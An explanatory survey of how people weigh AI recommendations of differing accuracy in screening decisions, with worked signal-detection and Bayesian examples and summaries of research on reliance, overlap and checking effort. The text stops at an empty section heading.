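# How people use AI recommendations of differing accuracy in screening decisions

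## Screening decisions and how reliance on advice is measured

A screening task is a series of binary decisions about which cases to pass and which to stop or examine further. An officer at an airport checkpoint looks at the X-ray image of a bag for a few seconds and either lets the bag through or orders a search. Recruiters decide whether to interview or reject each applicant, and radiologists reading mammograms decide whether to recall each patient. In many of these jobs, an AI system now also assesses each case and recommends an answer, but the person makes the final decision.

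AI quality, meaning how often the recommendations are right without human help, differs between systems and workplaces, so two equally skilled officers can receive advice of very different accuracy. Researchers study how much weight people give the AI's recommendation against their own judgement, whether they learn how accurate the AI is, and whether their final decisions improve. The answers depend a good deal on what researchers measure, which differs between studies.

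### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. An alarm is a hit if the bag holds a threat and a false alarm if the bag is harmless. A threat that sets off no alarm is a miss. The hit rate is the share of threats that set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that do, and the base rate is the share of all bags that hold a threat.

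Behind each alarm lies a graded amount of suspicion and a decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which the device or the officer calls for a search. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), stays the same when the threshold moves, because it measures how far apart the threats and the harmless bags lie on the scale of suspicion. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations. (Doctors use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different quantity.)

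Suppose that 1% of bags hold a threat, and that an aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 10,000 bags, the aid raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 that hold a threat and 990 of the 9,900 that are harmless. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%.

The aid is still useful. An alarm raises the chance that a bag holds a threat from 1% to 8%, and silence lowers it to about 0.11%. But an officer who opens every flagged bag will find no threat in eleven out of twelve, and may well conclude that the aid is poor. If half of all bags held a threat, 90% of the same aid's alarms would be correct.

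This aid is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 bags, so it is 90% accurate. That figure is almost useless for understanding what the aid does, as a comparison with two other aids shows.

| Aid | Threats found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90% |
| Same sensitivity (d′ = 2.56), stricter threshold | 59 | 99 | 37% | 98.6% |
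| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | none raised | 99% |

Accuracy rises down the table while the number of threats found falls to zero. Which aid a checkpoint should prefer depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a needless search, but accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

Experimenters often avoid the problem by making the two kinds of case equally common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten sets of human decisions made with and without AI advice. One set used 54 videos, half of them deepfakes. The AI classified 78% of the videos correctly, whereas giving the same answer every time would score 50%. At a checkpoint where targets are rare, 78% would be far less accurate than flagging no one.

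### Advice at once, or after a first answer

Most experiments on AI advice use one of two designs, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls concurrent and sequential. In the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the AI's recommendation together and gives one answer. In the sequential design, the person answers alone, sees the recommendation, and then answers again.

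Asking people for an answer before they see the advice lets the researcher see, case by case, whether the advice changed anything. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real workplaces never ask for an unaided answer first. The concurrent design is closer to such workplaces, but it doesn't show what each person would have decided without the AI. A researcher can estimate this only on average, by giving the same cases to people who get no advice.

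The sequential design predates the current interest in AI, and psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. A "judge" makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an "advisor", and may then revise their own. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, credit the system to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley.

### Follow rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the follow rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Both designs allow it, but it is easy to misread because it includes every case in which the person would have agreed anyway. For example, an officer who ignores the earlier aid with 90% hits and clears every bag will still match its recommendation on 8,920 of 10,000 bags, a follow rate of 89%, even though the aid had no influence on the decisions.

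*Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates the switch rate using only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The rate is the share of those cases in which the person then switched to the AI's answer, so it doesn't count agreement that existed before the advice. It requires a first answer, so it can't be measured in a purely concurrent experiment, where people see the advice from the start.

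In the ten data sets of Berger and colleagues, people look compliant if judged only by the follow rate and stubborn if judged only by the switch rate. On average, the person and the AI disagreed at first in about a third of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. If nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, these averages imply a follow rate of about 76% and a switch rate of about 29%.

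The meaning of "switch" can vary between papers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines the switch fraction as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Including all decisions in the denominator gives about 10% instead of 29% for the same data.

Numerical estimates call for another measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

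If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears advice of 163 and settles on 153, their weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Logg and colleagues note that averaging one's own estimate with that of a randomly chosen advisor, a weight of 0.5, is generally the accurate strategy, but that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice.

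An average weight can also mislead by hiding how individuals respond to advice. If four people in ten adopt the advice outright and six ignore it, the mean is 0.4, the same as if all ten had moved 40% of the way. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated these possibilities in more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. In screening, a person must either search a bag or not, so each disagreement with the advice ends in adoption or refusal. A weight of 0.35 from an estimation task therefore does not translate into a switch rate of 35%.

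These measures don't capture trust either. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards the system, from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an officer in a hurry may follow an aid without trusting it.

### Reliance and accuracy

How often people follow an AI's recommendations only loosely determines how good their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten, advising a person who follows it in seven out of ten. The person gets all ten decisions right if they override the three wrong recommendations, but only four right if they override three correct ones. Someone with no idea which recommendations are wrong can expect to get 58% of decisions right, less than the 70% they would get by following every recommendation.

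Many researchers measure reliance separately for correct and wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations that they don't switch to. Schoeffer and colleagues define the terms by how often people follow the AI overall. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more than 70% of the time is over-reliance, regardless of which recommendations people follow. The case-by-case definition of over-reliance is closer to the ordinary meaning, which is accepting advice when one's own judgement or further checking would have done better.

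Berger and colleagues treat accepting advice as a detection problem. Following correct advice is a hit, following wrong advice is a false alarm, and d′ here measures how well a person tells good recommendations from bad. The averages above, 34% for hits and 20% for false alarms, give a d′ of roughly 0.4, far below the baggage aid's 2.56. Participants also leaned towards rejecting advice. Following it more often would have helped where the AI was much more accurate than they were, but it would not have made them better at spotting its mistakes.

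An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw separate recommendations for each type of input, with explanations. The fuller advice raised "appropriate reliance", the share of trials on which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. People given the fuller advice followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The gain therefore came from greater compliance with an AI that was usually right, not from better judgement. Following every recommendation would have scored 75% on this measure.

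Behaviour can also change while accuracy barely does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made people accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it.

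### What to compare the result with

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two.

The averages from Berger and colleagues allow a rough calculation of all of these. The AI was right in 77 cases out of 100. Subtracting the 21 in which only the AI was right and adding the 13 in which only the person was right gives 69 for the human alone. With advice, people gained about seven correct decisions and lost between two and three, which puts the team at about 74. Always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would give 90. These figures come from rounded averages across very different tasks, so a one-point difference means nothing, but people did better with advice than without it and still did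 worse than the AI alone.

Researchers who reported only the first comparison would call this a success, while those who reported only the second would call it a failure and might recommend removing the human. The referee's 90 shows that the human judgements contained something the AI lacked. No real procedure can be relied on to reach that figure, because nobody knows in advance which side is right. The best achievable combination depends on how reliable each judge is and how much their errors overlap.

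Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. Some researchers, such as Schoeffer and colleagues, require only that the team be more accurate than the AI. The difference matters when the person is more accurate than the AI. In one set of book reviews that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people classified 88% correctly and the AI 84%, so a team that classified 86% correctly would meet the looser definition but do worse than people alone.

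### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Three labels recur in this literature. They name patterns of behaviour, and it is a mistake to use them as explanations.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done, and chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even though it outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies.

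Logg and colleagues coined the term "algorithm appreciation" for a seemingly opposite finding. People guessing someone's weight from a photograph gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see errors, while Logg and colleagues compared two sources of advice without showing any errors. Logg and colleagues observe that participants in the control conditions of the 2015 paper, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human, although later authors often cite that paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

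Automation bias is the oldest of the three terms and grew out of research on cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the classic definition to a 1998 paper by Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a substitute for vigilant checking. This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gives no prompt, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a monitoring aid. On six events where the aid gave no prompt, the aided group missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided group 0.18. Across all 100 events, however, the aided group made more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68).

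Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations of the pattern, that people are saving mental effort or that they trust the machine too much. Simple overtrust does not easily explain Skitka's results, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, at about 82% rather than the actual 94%, yet still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts.

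## How two imperfect judgements should be combined

Calling a person over-reliant or under-reliant on an AI assumes that there is a correct amount of reliance. Under probability theory, the correct amount is whatever leads the person to the decision most likely to be right, given all the evidence that they and the AI have. This is a fairer standard than expecting the person to choose correctly every time they and the AI disagree, because a real person could in principle meet it.

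### When two yes-or-no answers clash

Suppose a recruiter working alone judges 72.3% of applicants correctly. An AI also recommends whether to interview each applicant, and it is right either 75% or 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua used roughly these two levels in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with professional recruiters. Suppose too that half the applicants deserve an interview, that wrongly rejecting an applicant does as much harm as wrongly interviewing one, and that the recruiter and the AI are each as accurate on good applicants as on bad ones.

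When the recruiter and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, the 75% accurate AI is right and the recruiter wrong for 20.8% of applicants (0.75 × 0.277), and the reverse is true for 18.1% (0.25 × 0.723). The AI is therefore right in about 53% of disagreements. The 85% accurate AI is right in 68% of them.

If the AI is even slightly more accurate than the recruiter, the recruiter does best by siding with it whenever they disagree. This holds on average even if the two tend to make the same mistakes, because the share of cases in which only the AI is right, minus the share in which only the recruiter is right, always equals the difference between their accuracies. The recruiter then submits the AI's answer for every applicant, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

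The rule can fail when targets are rare, because two alarms together may justify an action that neither would justify alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. One alarm raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent alarms raise it to 83.1%. A clinic that treats only patients who are more likely ill than not would therefore treat after two alarms but not after one.

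### Adding up graded evidence

A less accurate judge's confidence can improve the joint decision even when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The recruiter's 72.3% accuracy is an average over cases where they are nearly guessing and cases where they are nearly certain. If the AI gives only a yes or a no, the recruiter should override it whenever their confidence in their own answer exceeds the AI's accuracy. That means being more than 75% sure to override the weaker AI and more than 85% sure to override the stronger one.

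If the AI also shows how strong its evidence is, the recruiter can do even better. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the applicant is suitable than if they are not. Suppose the recruiter's evidence favours the applicant by 3 to 1 and the AI's evidence counts against the applicant by 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 3 to 4, a 43% chance that the applicant is suitable, so the right decision is to reject. If the recruiter's evidence had favoured the applicant by 6 to 1, the combined odds would be 6 to 4 and the right decision would be to interview.

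Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds that the applicant is suitable = log prior odds + ℓ_H + ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the log-likelihood ratios of the human's and the AI's evidence. Both have a weight of one. The more accurate judge needs no extra weight because its evidence already tends to produce larger numbers. The sum is correct only if the two sets of evidence are independent given the truth about the applicant. The prior odds account for the base rate. If only 1% of bags hold a threat, the combined evidence must favour a threat by more than 99 to 1 for a threat to be more likely than not.

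The gain from combining evidence depends on how that evidence varies from case to case. If each judge's evidence follows bell curves of equal width, sensitivities combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

d′ of the ideal team = √(d′ of the human² + d′ of the AI²)

With even odds, a judge's d′ is twice the z-value of its accuracy. The recruiter's d′ is 1.18, and the two AIs' are 1.35 and 2.07. The ideal teams therefore have d′ values of 1.79 and 2.39, which correspond to accuracies of 81.5% and 88.4%.

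| What the recruiter combines | With the 75% AI | With the 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no answers | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Own graded evidence and the AI's yes or no | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Graded evidence from both | 81.5% | 88.4% |

The recruiter adds 6.5 points to the weaker AI but only 3.4 to the stronger one. The ideal recruiter with full graded evidence would override the weaker AI for about 17% of applicants and the stronger one for about 9%. The switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the recruiter adopts the AI's answer, would then be about 55% with the weaker AI and 73% with the stronger. In the ten data sets of Berger and colleagues, where people averaged 69% accuracy and the AI 77%, the switch rate was much lower, at about 29%, though those tasks differ from this model in many ways.

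These percentages depend on strong assumptions. Besides independence, bell curves and even odds, they require the recruiter to know how far to trust their own hunches, receive the AI's evidence in full, and examine each application as carefully with the AI as without it.

A benchmark can also be estimated from data, without assuming bell curves. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the best results anyone could achieve using people's decisions alone, and then using those decisions together with the AI's predictions. The difference is the most the AI could add to what people's decisions already reflect. In their crowdsourced experiment, people improved more with an AI that could add more.

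### When the person and the AI share evidence

The assumption that the two judgements are independent is the one most likely to fail in screening, because the officer and the AI often look at the same image. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI summary of an X-ray may help a novice but adds little for an expert who has already read the X-ray.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model above to include overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's. They treat evidence as equally informative cues, some available only to the person, some only to the AI and some to both. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A judge's capability, τ, is proportional to its number of cues and equals half the square of its d′.

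Overlap between the recruiter's cues and the AI's reduces the accuracy that even an ideal decision-maker can achieve. If the recruiter already had 30% of the AI's cues, this accuracy would fall from 81.5% to 78.1% with the 75% AI, and from 88.4% to 85.0% with the 85% AI. In the second case the recruiter would add almost nothing, because the 85% AI has about three times as many cues as the recruiter in this model, so 30% of its cues amount to 92% of the recruiter's.

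Amin and colleagues show that the overlap between an AI's judgement and a person's stays roughly constant if the AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, so a better AI does not necessarily overlap less. The overlap could change if the AI gained a new sensor or data source, or if people attended to different things.

People may also fail to allow for the overlap. Kong and colleagues describe them with two numbers. Awareness, a, runs from 0 for someone who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new to 1 for someone who perceives the overlap correctly. Trust, b, multiplies the weight that the person would otherwise give the AI's evidence, so a value of 1 means no discount and 0.5 means half weight. The resulting weights are:

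weight on own evidence = (τ_H − aλτ_A) ÷ (τ_H − a²λ²τ_A)

weight on the AI's evidence = b × τ_H(1 − aλ) ÷ (τ_H − a²λ²τ_A)

The ideal decision-maker has a = 1 and b = 1. If the two judges are equally capable and half of the AI's cues are shared, the ideal decision-maker gives each judge's evidence a weight of 0.67 to avoid counting the shared cues twice. Someone with a = 0 ignores the overlap, which economists call correlation neglect, and always gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of b.

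### How double-counting lets a better AI do harm

Suppose the recruiter has ten cues, each of which points towards the truth on average but carries some random error. Added with equal weight, they give 10 units of signal. Their independent errors partly cancel, so the noise grows only with the square root of the number of cues, to 3.16 units. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore also 3.16, which corresponds here to the recruiter's accuracy of 72.3%.

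If an AI's only cue is one of those ten, a recruiter who treats its advice as new evidence counts that cue twice. The signal rises to 11, but the noise rises to 3.61 because the other cues' errors cancel less of the doubled error. The signal-to-noise ratio drops to 3.05 and accuracy to 71.6%.

A better AI that repeats three of the ten cues reduces the team's accuracy slightly further, from 71.6% to 71.2%, even though the AI's own accuracy rises from 57.4% to 62.7%. The signal is now 13 and the noise 4.36, a ratio of 2.98. The harm comes from giving some cues extra weight relative to others, so it would disappear if the AI repeated all ten cues and doubled every weight.

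Distrust helps by reducing that extra weight. If an AI has four cues and the recruiter already has three of them, a recruiter who trusts it fully is right 72.1% of the time, slightly less than when working alone. With half trust, accuracy rises to 72.6%, because the new cue still counts while the shared ones distort the sum less. Half trust comes very close to the best possible weighting of the recruiter's and the AI's totals. Counting each of the eleven distinct cues once would give 73.3%, but nobody can do that from the two totals alone.

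All these losses are about a percentage point or less. In this model, double-counting can turn a small benefit into a small harm, but it cannot by itself explain large failures of human–AI teams. With the earlier 30% overlap, a recruiter who did not account for the overlap and fully trusted the AI would reach 78.1% with the weaker AI, the same as the ideal to one decimal place. With the stronger AI, the recruiter would reach 83.9%, about a percentage point below both the ideal and the AI alone.

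### Who should decide

For people who neglect overlap completely, Kong and colleagues derive two limits on the AI's capability:

lower limit = τ_H × (b + 2λ − 2) ÷ b

upper limit = τ_H × (2b − 1 + √((2b − 1)² + 8bλ)) ÷ (4bλ)

Below the lower limit the person does best alone, a region that Kong and colleagues call impairment. Between the limits the team is best, which is complementarity. Above the upper limit the AI is best alone, and they call this automation. If the lower limit is zero or negative, even a very weak AI helps. For the recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time, the limits translate into these ranges of AI accuracy:

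| Overlap | Trust | The team is best if the AI's accuracy is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | below 77.4% |
| 50% | 0.5 | below 75.9% |
| 90% | 1 | between 70.2% and 73.0% |
| 90% | 0.5 | between 67.7% and 72.8% |

More overlap narrows the range from both ends. Less trust lowers both limits, which protects people from a weak, repetitive AI but also means that the AI alone outperforms the team at a lower accuracy. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task, and can be below 1 for someone who double-counts.

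Kong and colleagues conclude that if people neglect any overlap, an improving AI will eventually do better alone. Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a related model of numerical estimates. Both results depend on people never changing how they use the advice. An ideal decision-maker with the same evidence would never do worse than the AI. So training people to allow for overlap, or designing the AI to supply what they lack, would extend the range in which the team is best.

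The limits above assume that the target is as likely to be present as absent, which is rarely true in screening. Kong and colleagues prove that, for people who neglect overlap, uneven odds only enlarge the regions in which the person alone or the AI alone does best. When the target is rare, the person and the AI therefore do best together under a narrower range of conditions, at least when accuracy is the goal.

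### What people do with the AI's evidence

Kong and colleagues reanalysed data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) to estimate how people weigh AI evidence in practice. Participants recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, two chatbots released in 2024. Some participants first answered each question alone, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

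The data cover 643 workers, but the estimates rest on 315 of them, who had answered alone first and then received a definite answer from the AI. Accuracy rose by 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%. The AI's capability decided whether the team was worth having:

| AI | Team accuracy | AI alone | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | Automation |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% | Boundary of complementarity and automation |

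The 0.8-point difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. After accounting for who had been right at first, Kong and colleagues found no sign that people treated the two AIs differently. About 93% of the difference in benefit came from GPT-4o being right more often, particularly where people were wrong.

But people did not take full advantage of the better model. In the original analysis by Chang and colleagues, which included conversations without a definite answer, the two AIs differed by an average of 25 points when working alone, but by only 5 points among people who had answered first.

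Kong and colleagues estimated trust at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), meaning that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. People still followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements because the AI's evidence was so strong. At its strongest, Kong and colleagues counted it as odds of 199 to 1, which a weight of 0.285 reduces to about 4.5 to 1. Those odds are still higher than the odds that people's own "very confident" answers were right, which were 3.7 to 1 (78.7%).

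The estimate probably overstates how much participants distrusted the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting the correct answers. Participants saw only one conversation, so they may have given the AI too little weight partly because they did not know how reliable it was on that question.

Kong and colleagues simulated what would happen if, when people disagreed with the AI, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and raised team accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only confidence and past performance, whereas people could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake.

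The data provide little evidence of how aware people were of the overlap. One estimation method puts this awareness at 0.315 and another at 1, the highest value allowed, although both reject the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap completely. Estimates of the overlap itself also depend on the method. The one Kong and colleagues prefer gives 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while the other gives 48% and 37%, reversing the order. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that people gave the AI too little weight than it does for the account of double-counting.

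These were also general-knowledge and reasoning questions with four options, not a screening task. Participants could ask the chatbot to explain its answers and check its algebra, which an officer who has a few seconds to judge a flagged bag cannot do.

### Too little trust in the AI, or too much in oneself

When a person makes a yes-or-no decision at even odds by adding up their own evidence and the AI's, only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision. Halving the weight on the AI's evidence therefore leads to the same decisions as doubling the weight on their own. Kong and colleagues' model has no separate term for overconfidence in one's own evidence, so some of that overconfidence may appear as distrust of the AI.

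Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate the two in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and reported probabilities as well as verdicts. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from GPT-4o that the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. With this help, people classified 73.3% of statements correctly. A statistical rule that combined their reported probabilities with the AI's classified 75.3% correctly.

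People did worse than the AI where it was confident and better where it was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. But they were far too certain of their own conclusions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues compared reports made with and without the AI, and estimated that people gave the AI's evidence about the right weight but gave their own too much. Earlier researchers had instead attributed radiologists' mistakes in using AI to too little confidence in it.

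The estimate assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance. If the estimate is right, people already weigh the AI's evidence correctly, so telling them how accurate the AI is would do little to improve their decisions. They would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

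## Models of effort and of learning about the AI

The combination rules above assume that a recruiter reads every application as carefully with the AI as without it, and knows how far to trust its advice. Both assumptions are doubtful. A recruiter who expects the AI to be right has less reason to read closely, and so has fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. Economists have modelled both problems, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about how much effort checking takes and how reliable it is.

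### When checking takes effort

In Dell'Acqua's model, every applicant is either good or bad, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants' scores have the density a·s^(a−1), which is higher near 1, where a is the AI's precision. Bad applicants' scores have the mirror-image density, a·(1−s)^(a−1). At a = 1 both densities are flat, so the score doesn't help tell good applicants from bad ones. As a grows, good applicants' scores bunch near 1 and bad applicants' scores near 0.

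If a share p of all applicants is good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant with score s is good:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The screener can decide on this probability alone or check the application, which in the model always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and a check subtracts C, which lies between 0 and ½. Checking therefore yields 1 − C, while accepting an applicant who is 95% likely to be good yields 0.95 on average. The screener does best to check only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the screener should check whenever deciding without a check carries more than a 10% chance of error.

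With a worthless AI and even odds, the screener checks every application and makes no mistakes. With a perfect AI, the screener checks none and still makes no mistakes. Between these extremes, the screener accepts some scores that are convincing but wrong. Team accuracy is therefore U-shaped. It starts at 100%, falls as the AI becomes more precise, and eventually rises back to 100%. A more precise AI gives better advice on each application, but it also leads the screener to check fewer of them. Accuracy falls as long as the loss from checking less is larger than the gain from better advice.

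The size of the effect is easy to calculate when half the applicants are good. The team then errs only when a good applicant scores below some cut-off t or a bad one scores above 1 − t, so its error rate is t^a, where (t/(1−t))^(a−1) = C/(1−C). The AI alone errs with probability 0.5^a, so a is 2 for an AI that is 75% accurate and 2.74 for one that is 85% accurate.

| Cost of a check (C) | Checked with the 75% AI | Checked with the 85% AI | Team errors with the 75% AI | Team errors with the 85% AI |
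|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 49% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 32% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

The 75% accurate AI leads to fewer errors than the 85% accurate one only when checking takes little effort, and the two lead to equally many errors when the effort of checking, C, is just above 0.2. Team accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as AI accuracy rises, and the lowest point of the curve depends on C. At C = 0.1, the team is least accurate with an AI that is about 85% accurate, so improving the AI from 75% to 85% lowers team accuracy throughout. At C = 0.3, the lowest point is at about 75%, so the same improvement raises team accuracy.

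Even in the top row, the screener is better off with the more accurate AI, because the effort it saves them is worth about five times as much to them as the lost accuracy. The employer is worse off, because it is affected by the mistakes but saves no effort, since the screener does the checking.

An employer could respond by buying a worse AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, where an employer who needs a person's effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. The employer could instead pay people more for correct decisions. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. If a check costs someone the equivalent of $1 and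 catches an error one time in ten, the reward for a correct decision must exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile. If it catches an error one time in a hundred, the reward must exceed $100.

### If checks can fail

Dell'Acqua assumed perfect checking to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that fallible checks would make the curve J-shaped instead of U-shaped. Allowing for fallible checks matters more than this change in shape suggests.

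Suppose a check gives the recruiter only an independent yes-or-no verdict that is right 72.3% of the time, like the unaided recruiter in the earlier examples. If the AI's score makes one answer 70% likely, checking can add only 2.3 points of accuracy. At C = 0.1, the recruiter will check only when the likelier answer has a probability below 62.3%. Team accuracy is then much higher with the 85% AI (86.9%) than with the 75% AI (79.0%). Accuracy falls below the unaided 72.3% only with very weak AIs. With one that is right about 59% of the time, it would be 71.3%.

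If checking takes this much effort, the recruiter's checks would have to be right at least about 98% of the time for the 75% AI to lead to better results than the more accurate one. A better AI can therefore do harm in this model by reducing effort, but the model gives little reason to expect this when people's own judgement is mediocre. If such people do worse with a better AI, as Dell'Acqua reports from his experiment with recruiters, something other than this model must explain it.

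The left arm of the U also depends on good applicants being reasonably common. If only one applicant in 20 is good and C is 0.1, a screener with no AI would reject everyone unread and be right 95% of the time. Even with perfect checks, the 75% AI would increase effort, because it would make 12% of the applications worth checking. Errors would fall from 5% to 2.3%, or to 1.3% with the 85% AI. In a related model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, machine advice always makes decisions more accurate but often makes people work harder (ESMT Berlin, 2023).

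Dell'Acqua also proves that distrust never reduces accuracy in his model. Someone who underestimates the AI finds its scores less convincing and checks more often, and the model assumes that every extra check uncovers the truth. He notes that this assumption excludes cases in which the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person.

With the fallible recruiter, a little distrust of the AI still helps. Treating the 85% AI as if it were 75% accurate would raise team accuracy from 86.9% to 87.4%, because the recruiter would make some checks that improve accuracy but aren't worth the effort to them. Ignoring the AI altogether would bring accuracy back down to 72.3%.

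In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. But this made their own judgement only slightly less precise, and more precise AI information still improved their decisions. On that evidence, the reduced effort lowers accuracy by less than the AI's information raises it, at least in online fact-checking.

### Paying for each bit of certainty

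In Dell'Acqua's model, a check takes the same effort however much remains unknown. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, assume instead that the effort depends on how much uncertainty an investigation removes, and that people choose how thoroughly to investigate. They prove that if there are only two possibilities, such as a good or a bad applicant, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions.

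Suppose a recruiter finds it worth investigating a candidate until they are 90% sure either way. If the AI moves them from 50% to 70% before they begin, they investigate less but still stop at 90%. If it moves them to 95%, they don't investigate at all, and are surer than they would have been alone. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, a recruiter who is 95% sure skips a check that would have made them 100% sure. The harm thus comes from assuming that people can only check fully or not at all.

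Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, advice can do harm if a case could be one of three or more types, even when the decision is yes or no. In their example, treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 to the 30% who are mildly ill, and −3 to the other 60%. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding, and treatment has an average benefit of 0.364 per patient.

When an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients at once. Among the remaining patients, those whom treatment would harm outnumber the mildly ill two to one, so the doctor no longer thinks further tests are worth the cost and treats none of these patients. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because the mildly ill go untreated. After subtracting the cost of the tests, the doctor is still better off than without the AI. Screening often has this structure,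 since a bag can hold several kinds of threat and an AI may detect only some of them.

### Overestimating the AI

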